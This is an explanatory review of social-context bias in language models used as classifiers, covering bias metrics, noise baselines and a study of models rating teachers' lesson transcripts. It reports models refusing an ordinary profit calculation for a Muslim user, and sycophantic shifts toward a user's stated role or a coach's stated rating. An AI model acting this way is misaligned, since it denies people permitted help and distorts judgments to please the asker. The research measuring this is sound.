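# Social-context bias in language models used as classifiers, and preference-optimisation methods for reducing it

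## Language models as classifiers and the problem of irrelevant social information

Social-context bias is a shift in a language model's judgment of a text caused by irrelevant information about the person who wrote or spoke it. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of writing to continue any text it receives, and that its developers then train further to follow instructions. People now use these models to mark essays, flag abusive posts and rate recorded lessons. If an essay gets a lower mark when the prompt mentions its author's disability, the mark no longer measures only the essay. Researchers have found such shifts in several tasks and have tried to remove them by rewording the prompt or retraining the model. Retraining can remove the bias but also the model's ability to tell a good text from a bad one.

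### Classification by prompt

Until a few years ago, anyone who wanted a program to label text usually had to train one for the purpose. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe a typical example, a neural network trained to spot toxic comments using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that human raters had marked as toxic or not. Prompt-based classification skips this training. The user describes the task to a general language model in ordinary words, pastes in the text and asks for a label or a score. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, gave four models a three-sentence prompt with instructions to identify hateful content, judge the entire input and answer only "hateful" or "not hateful".

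Software can take a language model's verdict from the text it generates, or from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers before generating one. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, uses the probabilities. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) explains that the model receives a written policy along with the text and is asked whether the text breaks that policy. Its score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

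Prompted language models are displacing older classifiers in content moderation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) say that Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, became the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Chance and Chang find that platforms are replacing it with language models and giving them a written moderation policy to apply.

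The change matters for bias because it lets more information into the input. The Wikipedia classifier took only a comment, whereas a prompt can include anything the user, or the software that assembles the prompt, adds, and all of it can affect the answer.

### A rating that should not move

Suppose a school district uses a language model to give teachers feedback on their lessons. The model receives the transcript of a mathematics lesson and a rubric for classroom management, which asks how well the teacher encourages good behaviour and redirects bad behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 7, it gives the lesson a 5. Someone then runs the same transcript with an added sentence saying that the teacher entered their first teaching job without completing any formal training, and the model gives the lesson a 4.

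In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) found that sentences about a teacher's training change the ratings. In one model, the favourable and unfavourable versions produced ratings that differed by more than a point on average. School systems commonly collect teachers' experience and qualifications, so a program that builds prompts from their records could easily include these details.

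The 4 is a mistake because someone who can read the lesson learns nothing more about how it went from the teacher's CV. Training may well make people better at running a classroom, but any effect it had on this lesson is already visible on the page, in whether the class settled when the teacher asked.

Taking a teacher's training into account could slightly improve a model's guess at an observer's score, but it would not give a district the rating of the lesson it asked for. A transcript leaves out faces, most tone of voice and other things an observer in the room would have noticed. If trained teachers tend to do better on these, knowing about the training helps predict the score. But the model would then be filling the gaps in one teacher's record with the average of other teachers who have similar qualifications, and two people who taught the same lesson word for word would get different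 marks if their training differed.

Such information is usually called "spurious", meaning that it is irrelevant to the task as someone has defined it, so a good classifier should ignore it even if it correlates with the right answer. Nam and Demszky assume that the added context is unrelated to the question, and count any systematic response to it as error.

Social information is one of several kinds of irrelevant information that can sway a language model's judgement. Language models also serve as judges of other models' answers, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts the irrelevant features that sway these judges into four groups. Three of them are superficial quality, which includes answer length and an assertive tone; presentation, which includes the order in which answers appear; and surrounding context, which includes the bandwagon effect. Gender and race cues form a separate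 group because they act as "proxies for social group membership rather than task competence".

### When the same fact is relevant

Whether the sentence about training is spurious depends on what the district is deciding. If it is choosing which new teachers to place in an introductory course on classroom management, "entered their first teaching job without completing any formal training" may be the most useful line in the file, and a model that ignored it would be a bad model.

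The problem is harder in content moderation, because the relevance of a speaker's identity can vary from one post to the next. A remark about going out for lunch is harmless whoever makes it, but a reclaimed slur, which members of a community now use among themselves with pride or affection, can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of a slur sometimes requires establishing the speaker's social identity. *COBRA Frames* (2023), a scheme for reasoning about offensive statements, includes the identities of speaker and listener as part of the context.

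Human raters respond to this information too. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them, the average score was 0.55 when workers saw only the text and 0.44 when the instructions pointed out the dialect or the author's likely race. That drop would count as bias by the standard of the lesson-rating task, but Sap and colleagues present it as a correction because, they argue, the workers had been misreading ordinary speech in an unfamiliar dialect.

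Even when the speaker's group is known and plainly relevant, however, there may be no single correct label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities annotate 300 posts containing slurs aimed at their own groups. The questions included whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. Agreement within each community lay between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

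Whether a speaker's identity is relevant depends largely on the written policy. Chance and Chang point out that the hate category of LlamaGuard 3, Meta's moderation model, covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Affectionate use of the word within a group does neither, so applying this rule faithfully requires some idea of who is talking. If a forum banned the word outright, the speaker's identity would be irrelevant. A model trained to disregard speakers' identities in every task would therefore be fairer to teachers but worse at applying Meta's rule.

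### The author, the user and the persona

Identity can have several roles in a prompt, and research on bias in language models does not always distinguish them. In the lesson example, the added sentence describes the teacher, who is the person being judged. Malik and colleagues do the same for hate speech by putting "The Indian person said" before a statement.

A prompt can also describe the person asking. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told models about the user's religion, race, age or other traits, then gave them ordinary problems. In one example, a model that had attempted to calculate the profit on a house sale refused the same problem for a Muslim user, saying that the question promoted illegal activity. The paper calls this personalization bias. Most of it occurs outside classification, but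 it can affect a classifier when the user has a stake in the result. For the same lesson transcript, Nam and Demszky compare a user who writes "I am a teacher" and asks about their own lesson with a coach who is evaluating someone else's. A higher score for the teacher would be an example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or please the person asking.

A persona is an identity that the prompt tells the model itself to adopt. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, used instructions such as "You are {persona}" and told the model to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities in its answers. Under the persona of a physically disabled person, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average 33% lower across 24 reasoning datasets than under that of an able-bodied person. This shows a real stereotype, but it is only indirect evidence about classification,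 because the model was told to answer in character, whereas a sentence about a teacher's training gives no such instruction.

Models have also confused these roles. When Vijjini and colleagues used the bare statement "My identity is {identity}", the models took the user's identity for their own in 92.3% of checks, giving replies like "As a physically disabled person, I cannot answer". Putting "You are a helpful assistant" before "I am {identity}" reduced the figure to zero. A carelessly worded experiment on user identity may therefore measure persona effects without anyone noticing.

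Social-context bias in classification involves cues about the author or speaker, and cues about the user when those change the label. Persona experiments are mainly useful as background.

### Stated and suggested identity

An explicit cue states the identity, as in "The Indian person said, 'Let's go eat food today'". An implicit cue only suggests it, through dialect, a name or a style of writing. In Malik and colleagues' study, the implicit version of that sentence is "Chalo na, let's go eat some food today", which opens with the Hindi for "let's go". Implicit cues can strongly influence a model's output. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American English, though no prompt mentioned race.

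The distinction affects what an institution can remove before the text reaches the model. A district can delete the sentence about a teacher's training from a transcript, and a school can remove the names from essays, but removing a dialect requires rewriting what the person said.

Whether a cue is explicit or conveyed through dialect also affects how far one can trust an experiment. An explicit cue leaves the original words unchanged but may alter how they are read. Adding "The Indian person said" turns the text into a report of someone's speech, and Malik and colleagues ask the model about the entire input. Changing the dialect requires changing the words, which can also change the meaning. Malik and colleagues had a language model do the rewriting, and in one of their printed examples a threat to shoot children became, in "British" English, a proposal to give them a bashing. The label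 changed from hateful to not hateful, which could be due to the change in meaning, the dialect or both. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, instead used 2,019 tweets in African American English that human annotators had put into Standard American English. This is safer, but the meaning could still have changed. They also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the models' ratings more unequal, whereas earlier work had found the hidden form of the prejudice to be stronger.

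### Bias in earlier text classifiers

Text classifiers had a version of this problem before people began prompting language models. Dixon and colleagues noticed that early versions of their Wikipedia model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the fault to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the model had learned to associate the word itself with toxicity. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, reported that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic, though neither sentence reveals anything about its author. Dialect had a similar effect even when the text named no group. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and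 Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and found racial bias in every one, with tweets in African American English generally labelled "abusive" at substantially higher rates. One classifier trained by Sap and colleagues wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

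Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias around identity words by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the over-represented terms and training the network again, with almost no loss of general accuracy. Perspective API later adopted the technique, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found the bias in the newer version smaller but still present. Current systems still have the underlying weakness. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), two of whom work for the safety company Tuteliq, tested five open systems, including two recent moderation models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that resemble them.

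### Two ways of retraining a model

Someone who writes prompts for a language model cannot rebalance the text it learned from, but they can train it a little further if they have access to its weights (the internal numbers that determine how probable each possible answer is). Two kinds of further training are relevant here.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on correct answers. Each example contains a transcript, the rubric and an expert's score, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to make that score a more probable response. With enough examples, the model's ratings should come closer to the experts'. But nothing in the procedure specifically discourages the model from using the teacher's training to decide the score. If the examples mentioned training, and trained teachers had usually scored higher, fine-tuning could even strengthen the model's reliance on that information.

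Each example in preference training has a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected, and the training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Often a person has picked the better answer, but for this kind of bias the model can supply both. Its rating of the lesson without the sentence about training becomes the chosen answer, and its rating with the sentence becomes the rejected one. Preference training then teaches the model to favour the chosen rating even when the prompt includes the sentence. Nam and Demszky build on a method of this type called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

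Such a comparison does not measure whether the model's rating is accurate. A model may give a lesson a 5 regardless of any sentence about the teacher's training, while an expert gave it a 2. A model that rates every transcript 4 is useless for rating lessons, even though it has no bias about teachers' training.

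## How the effect of a social cue is measured

To measure social-context bias, researchers compare a model's judgment of a text with the judgment it would have given if the author had been different. They have defined this comparison in several ways, and a model that passes under one definition can fail under another.

### What stays fixed and what changes

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Their definition relies on a causal model, a set of equations for which facts about a person bring about which others. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other observed facts, and Ŷ(a) the prediction for a person had their attribute been a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

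P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. To find the right-hand side, one infers the person's background factors from the observed facts, sets the attribute to a′ and works out what would have followed. The background factors stay fixed, and anything the attribute causes may change. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, but the price is still unfair, since the same customer with a different race might have bought a different car.

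This definition fits the lesson ratings badly. With more training, the teacher might have taught a better lesson, which would have changed the transcript. If training were the protected attribute, even a rating that depended only on the transcript could violate the definition.

Garg and colleagues test a classifier by replacing only one identity word in a comment with another and keeping the remaining words. If f(x) is the classifier's toxicity score for a comment x, and x′ is the comment after the replacement, the classifier passes when |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every such pair, where ε is a small tolerance. The researchers stress that they are changing words and not anyone's actual identity, so they don't have to say what a person of another race would have written. Experiments that add a sentence about a teacher to a prompt work the same way, because they leave the transcript unchanged.

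*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to any feature that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when the task is to guess a reviewer's star rating. For such a feature Z, X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z and all else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

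Outside an experiment, researchers don't see both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what conditions an invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data. The conditions depend on how the data arose. A reviewer's opinion of a film produces the review, so among reviews with the same true star rating, the predictions should not vary with genre. The text of a product review, however, produces its "helpful" votes. If the review's tone and those votes are linked by a common cause, such as the type of product, the predictions should not vary with tone across the reviews as a whole. When Z is a protected attribute like race, fairness researchers call these two conditions equalized odds and demographic parity, respectively. Meeting them does not prove invariance, because they concern whole distributions, and the scores of individual texts could still depend on Z. A prompt experiment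 avoids this problem because the researcher can write both versions of each text.

### Sensitivity, flips and gaps

For numerical scores, Nam and Demszky use the mean signed difference, or sensitivity:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ ( f(xᵢ, c⁺) − f(xᵢ, c⁻) )

Here N is the number of transcripts, xᵢ is one of them, and f(xᵢ, c) is the model's rating of xᵢ with the cue c in the prompt. The favourable cue c⁺ might say that the teacher has a graduate degree in mathematics, and the less favourable cue c⁻ might say that the teacher has a certificate in teaching elementary mathematics. Both versions contain a cue, so if every mention of credentials lowered the rating by half a point, the sensitivity would still be zero.

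Averaging signed changes can also hide a bias, because positive and negative changes cancel out. Suppose that switching from the unfavourable to the favourable cue changes the ratings of four lessons by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The sensitivity is (1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0, although the cue changed every rating. Averaging the absolute values, as Garg and colleagues do, gives 1.

This kind of cancellation happens in practice. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) examined how storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory affects bias. On one dataset, 21% of responses flipped even where the overall bias score showed no significant change. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) measures stereotypes with both a signed and an unsigned score, because opposite effects for the same group would cancel across attributes in the signed score.

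For labels, the usual measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (number of texts whose label changes) / N

Malik and colleagues compare each statement that carries an ethnic marker with the unmarked original. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses a flip rate to audit 18 language models that rate call-centre staff, on 3,000 real transcripts. A flip rate counts every changed answer, so opposite changes cannot cancel, and the rate for the four lessons above would be 100%. But it doesn't show the direction of the changes, and it can miss small changes in the model's confidence. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer is still "yes", so they prefer to compare the probabilities.

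Some language models judge by choosing the better of two answers, and here a researcher can swap the labels attached to the pair. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, told judges, for instance, that an educated author wrote the first answer and an uneducated author the second, then reversed the labels. They also counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned the label. They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap. Their tables, however, report something else:

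verdict shift = (share of pairs where the judge picks the first answer under labels a, b) − (the same share under labels b, a)

If 10 verdicts out of 100 change in favour of the educated author and 10 change against, the share of changed verdicts is 20% but the tabulated figure is zero. The near-zero values that Marioriyad and colleagues report for gender therefore show that the judges had no overall preference for men or women, though individual verdicts may still have changed.

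Unlike the measures above, gaps in accuracy between groups can be measured only if the right answers are known. For a toxicity classifier, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless ones that it doesn't flag. The gaps between groups a and b are |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| and |TNR(a) − TNR(b)|, and equalized odds requires both to be zero. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier that had such a gap between tweets in African American English and tweets in white-aligned English. These measurements use text that people really wrote, but the groups may have written about different subjects, and the "right" answers may themselves be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records, where a clean record means only that the police never caught the person.

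A model can do well on one type of measure and badly on the other. When Garg and colleagues replaced every identity word with the same placeholder, the average counterfactual gap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to zero, but the gap in true positive rates between comments mentioning different groups rose from 0.082 to 0.114.

### Separating the cue from noise

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software usually picks each word partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent, a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient, ten times on each of 16 invented cases, keeping the patient's description the same. Its decisions differed between two runs of the same case 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution over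 a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

For the first of these agents, a flip rate of 9% after a change in the patient's stated race would be no evidence of racial bias. It would not be evidence of fairness either. Suppose that the model sends a patient to intensive care with probability p under one description and q under another. Two independent runs then disagree with probability

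p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ ( 2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q) ) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the average rate at which the model disagrees with itself, which Bellibatlu and colleagues call the instability floor. The effect of the description is squared, so a moderate effect adds very little to the flip rate. If the second description raises the probability of intensive care from 0.5 to 0.6, ten more patients in every hundred would go there, but the expected flip rate would be 50%, the same as for two runs with the first description.

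A signed average would detect that shift, because random changes go up about as often as down and mostly cancel. Nam and Demszky checked this by running each model twice with no cue, and the average ratings differed by at most 0.05 points. This difference is a suitable baseline for their sensitivity measure but not for a flip rate, because individual ratings could still have changed a good deal in both directions.

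Repeating a prompt measures randomness, but it cannot show whether a model is responding to the social content of a cue or would respond to any change of wording. Yang and colleagues tested this on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions, comparing its edits with paraphrases that changed about as many words. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant. But they found a clear gender bias when the task was to guess people's occupations from short biographies. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses simpler controls, such as replacing "said" with "stated" or "Monday" with "Tuesday".

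Malik and colleagues report neither kind of baseline. They did set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to 0. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that with this setting, three of four models run on their own machines always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but a model they accessed over the internet did not. Malik and colleagues also used internet access, so some of the flips in the hate speech experiment may have nothing to do with ethnicity. The differences between ethnicities are more reliable when the cue is explicit, because every version then uses the same template.

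Some effects are much too large to be noise. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning the same prompts changed models' choices in a triage task by 1.1 percentage points on average, while the influences added to the prompt changed them by 15 points.

### Statistical significance and size

Random changes seldom cancel exactly, so researchers also test whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. The test should be paired, comparing scores for the same text. Scores can differ by several points from one lesson to another, so comparing two separate sets of lessons could easily miss a half-point shift.

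Nam and Demszky use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which discards shifts of zero, ranks the rest by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the increases and decreases separately. If the cue has no effect, the two sums should be about equal. With shifts of +1, −1, +1 and −1, all four tie at rank 2.5 and both sums are 5, so this test misses the cancelling bias too. For yes-or-no labels, McNemar's test similarly compares the number of flips in each direction.

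A significant shift need not be large. If a cue raises the ratings of 40 lessons out of 1,000 by one point and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is only 0.04, but 40 changes in the same direction would happen by chance less than once in 500 billion tries. If a cue raises every rating by two points in a study of only four lessons, the average shift is 50 times as large. But four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, too often to meet the usual threshold of one in twenty. In Nam and Demszky's results for their smallest Llama model, a shift of 0.04 on one question is significant and a shift of 1.05 on another is not, probably because the larger shift was less consistent from lesson to lesson.

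### Why robustness and accuracy belong together

A model that ignores social cues may still rate lessons badly. Nam and Demszky use two measures of accuracy. The first is root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical distance between the model's rating ŷ and the expert's rating y that gives extra weight to large misses:

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² )

The second is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which depends only on the order of the ratings. It is the correlation between the lessons' ranks under the model's ratings and their ranks under the expert's. ρ is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

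Suppose an expert rates four lessons 3, 4, 4 and 5. A model that answers 4 every time has an RMSE of 0.71, while a model that answers 1, 2, 2 and 3 has an RMSE of 2. But the second model ranks the lessons exactly as the expert does, so its ρ is 1, and adding two points to each of its ratings would make them perfect. The first model's ratings cannot be used to identify the weakest lesson. Its ρ is undefined because the calculation divides by the spread of the model's ranks, which is zero.

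The constant model would still get a perfect result on every measure of sensitivity to cues. Its sensitivity and flip rate are zero, and it satisfies the definitions of Kusner et al., Garg et al. and Veitch et al. Kusner et al. acknowledge that their definition does not consider how good a predictor is.

Nam and Demszky ran into this problem when they retrained models. One version of a Qwen model gave every lesson the same rating (RMSE 1.62). Another distinguished between lessons (ρ = 0.23) but had a worse RMSE of 1.80. A third also gave every lesson the same rating, but its RMSE was 2.93 because that rating was further from the experts' average. Anyone who looked only at bias and RMSE would have chosen the first version.

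A program that always gives the same answer can also score well on plain accuracy when one label is much more common than the other. In Malik and colleagues' data, 2,400 of the 3,000 statements are not hateful. A program that always answered "not hateful" would be right 80% of the time and would never change its answer in response to a social cue. GPT-3.5-turbo was right 82% of the time. A low bias score therefore means little unless the model also does well on a measure where always answering "not hateful" would not, such as rank correlation or the share of hateful statements it catches.

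### When group membership should change the answer

In the tests described so far, the right answer has been the same for every group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that it often differs. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on the assumption that a fair model treats groups alike. Their own benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and in half of them the right answer distinguishes between two groups. In one question, a clothing store bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and the model must choose which headpiece the store might refuse to let an interviewee wear. The right answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice.

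They score the answers with two measures:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where the groups differ, A is the number of right answers, B the number that pick the wrong group, and C the number that treat the groups alike. On the other questions, D and E are the numbers of answers that wrongly single out one group or the other. A model that always treated groups alike would have a difference awareness of 0. Its contextual awareness would be 0/0, which is undefined, as is the rank correlation of a constant model.

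Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed their answer to neither men nor women after such an instruction.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes the usual explanation, proposing that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they must also decide what follows from them. Asking models to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. Difference-awareness scores also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with 22 prompt combinations. On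 questions about which of two phrases is more harmful, its score ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

Wang and colleagues' objection applies less to some classifiers, such as a model that rates lessons. Their questions are about groups, whereas a lesson-rating model receives a transcript and a rubric that defines what counts. Half of their benchmarks also depend on values that people can reasonably dispute, for example that stereotypical assumptions about a person do more harm than other assumptions.

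The objection is stronger for toxicity. Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so the two should get different scores. When they trained a classifier to give such pairs nearly equal scores, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that changing the identity word would change the correct label in 27 of these. The new classifier caught only 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, and changing the identity word would not have changed the correct label in any of them.

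Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide what is spurious in each application. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make that decision separately for each example. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, labelled each pair by whether the difference matters to the answer, and trained for consistency only on pairs where it does not.

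### Whether a stated identity stands in for a real one

Even where identity should not matter, a sentence about someone's identity may be a poor substitute for the person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that counterfactual fairness requires choosing which alternative worlds to consider and what the person would be like in them. Prompt experiments avoid this choice by changing only the words, but they then measure the model's response to those words rather than to the person. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which swaps patient descriptions.

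If a cue is a good substitute for a user's identity, different cues for the same identity should give similar results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts in which users asked three models for advice on health, salaries or the law. They signalled race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement, and measured how much the cue changed the answer to each prompt. These changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but only 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group.

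The choice of cue could reverse the apparent bias. In 8 of the 9 combinations of task and model, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, by margins too large to be chance. A study using a single cue would have found a bias in the opposite direction to the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

One reason is that models do not recognise every cue equally well. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama-3.1 answered "Black" for 99.4% of prompts that explicitly identified the user as Black, 14.5% of prompts in African American English and under 2% of prompts that included a Black user's earlier conversations. Recognition is only part of the explanation, because OLMo-2 never guessed "Black" from dialect yet had the largest dialect disparities of the three models. The wording itself must have affected its answers.

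These experiments concern people asking for advice, and cues about the author of a text may work differently. Still, they make it risky to predict from "The Black person said" how a moderation system will treat posts written by Black users. Finding that out requires testing the system on real posts, including their differences in subject and style.

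## The classroom experiment: rating teachers from transcripts

Nam and Demszky used only explicit social cues and tested seven models on real lessons that experts had already scored. Their experiment therefore shows both how far a cue moves a model's ratings and how closely the ratings match the experts' scores without it.

### The lessons and the experts' scores

The lessons come from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) research project, which filmed mathematics lessons in American fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms between 2010 and 2013. In *The NCTE Transcripts*, Demszky and Hill (2022) released anonymised transcripts of 1,660 lessons by 317 teachers in four school districts. The transcripts average 5,733 words, 88% of them spoken by the teacher. The teachers are 65% white and 84% female, with about ten years' experience on average. Users of the data must agree never to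 build tools that surveil and punish teachers.

Trained observers watched videos of the lessons and scored them with two rubrics. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) applies to any subject, and observers give a score from 1 to 7 for each 15 minutes of the lesson. For Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI), they give a score from 1 to 3 for each seven and a half minutes. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, Wang and Demszky (2023) chose seven items from the two rubrics and condensed the manuals' descriptions to fit in a prompt. Nam and Demszky reuse them.

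Three of the items come from CLASS: classroom management, instructional dialogue (discussion that builds understanding) and positive climate (warmth and respect). The MQI items are explanations (does the teacher say why a procedure works?), remediation (does the teacher get to the root of a student's mistake?), imprecision in mathematical language, and student reasoning, which Nam and Demszky also call student engagement. A high score is bad only for imprecision.

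The experts' scores are an imprecise standard for measuring accuracy. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) found that different observers' scores for the same lesson had rank correlations of only 0.27 to 0.32 on these four MQI items, although the observers had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. The observers had also watched the lesson, whereas a language model only reads the transcript. These problems make the accuracy figures less informative but do not affect the sensitivities.

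Nam and Demszky set aside 669 transcripts for testing. More than 89% of the experts' scores are in the middle of the scale, so a random sample would have included few clearly good or bad lessons. Nam and Demszky therefore chose up to 50 low-scoring and up to 50 high-scoring lessons for each of the seven items. Rank correlations tend to be higher in a sample with more extreme scores than in a sample of ordinary lessons.

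### The cues

The prompt starts with the cue, followed by the transcript and an instruction to rate the teacher "based on the classroom transcript", with a description of the item. Every transcript appears with both the favourable and the unfavourable version of each cue, whatever the real teacher's background.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | over ten years of teaching mathematics | no earlier years of teaching it |
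| Formal education | six or more graduate-level classes in mathematics and how to teach it | no such classes |
| Certification | a teacher education programme before the first job, with the university named | no formal training before the first job |
| Educational attainment | a graduate degree in mathematics, National Board Certification and an elementary teaching certificate | only the elementary teaching certificate |
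| Asker's role | a teacher asking about their own lesson | a coach asking about someone else's |
| Stated rating | a coach who would give the lesson the top score | a coach who would give it a 1 |
| Demographic | a white woman | an Asian, Black or Pacific Islander man |

Nam and Demszky label the white woman's profile favourable and the minority profiles unfavourable because white women are the largest group among American public school teachers.

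Three of the models are commercial: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other four are small models whose weights anyone can download, two from Meta's Llama family (3 and 8 billion weights) and two from Alibaba's Qwen family (3 and 7 billion).

### How far the ratings moved

The table gives the sensitivities for instructional dialogue, the item with the largest effects. A positive number means the favourable version got the higher average rating.

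| Cue | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Formal education | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Certification | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Educational attainment | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Asker's role | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
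| Stated rating | 2.82 | 1.59 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| White woman against Black man | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.52 | −0.63 | −0.10 | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| No cue, run twice | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

The paper's headline result is that Gemini rated the same lessons 1.48 points higher on average when the prompt said the teacher had taken graduate-level classes than when it said the teacher had taken none. This is the largest effect of any fact about the teacher. GPT-5 showed a larger effect, 2.82 points, but it was responding to someone else's opinion of the lesson.

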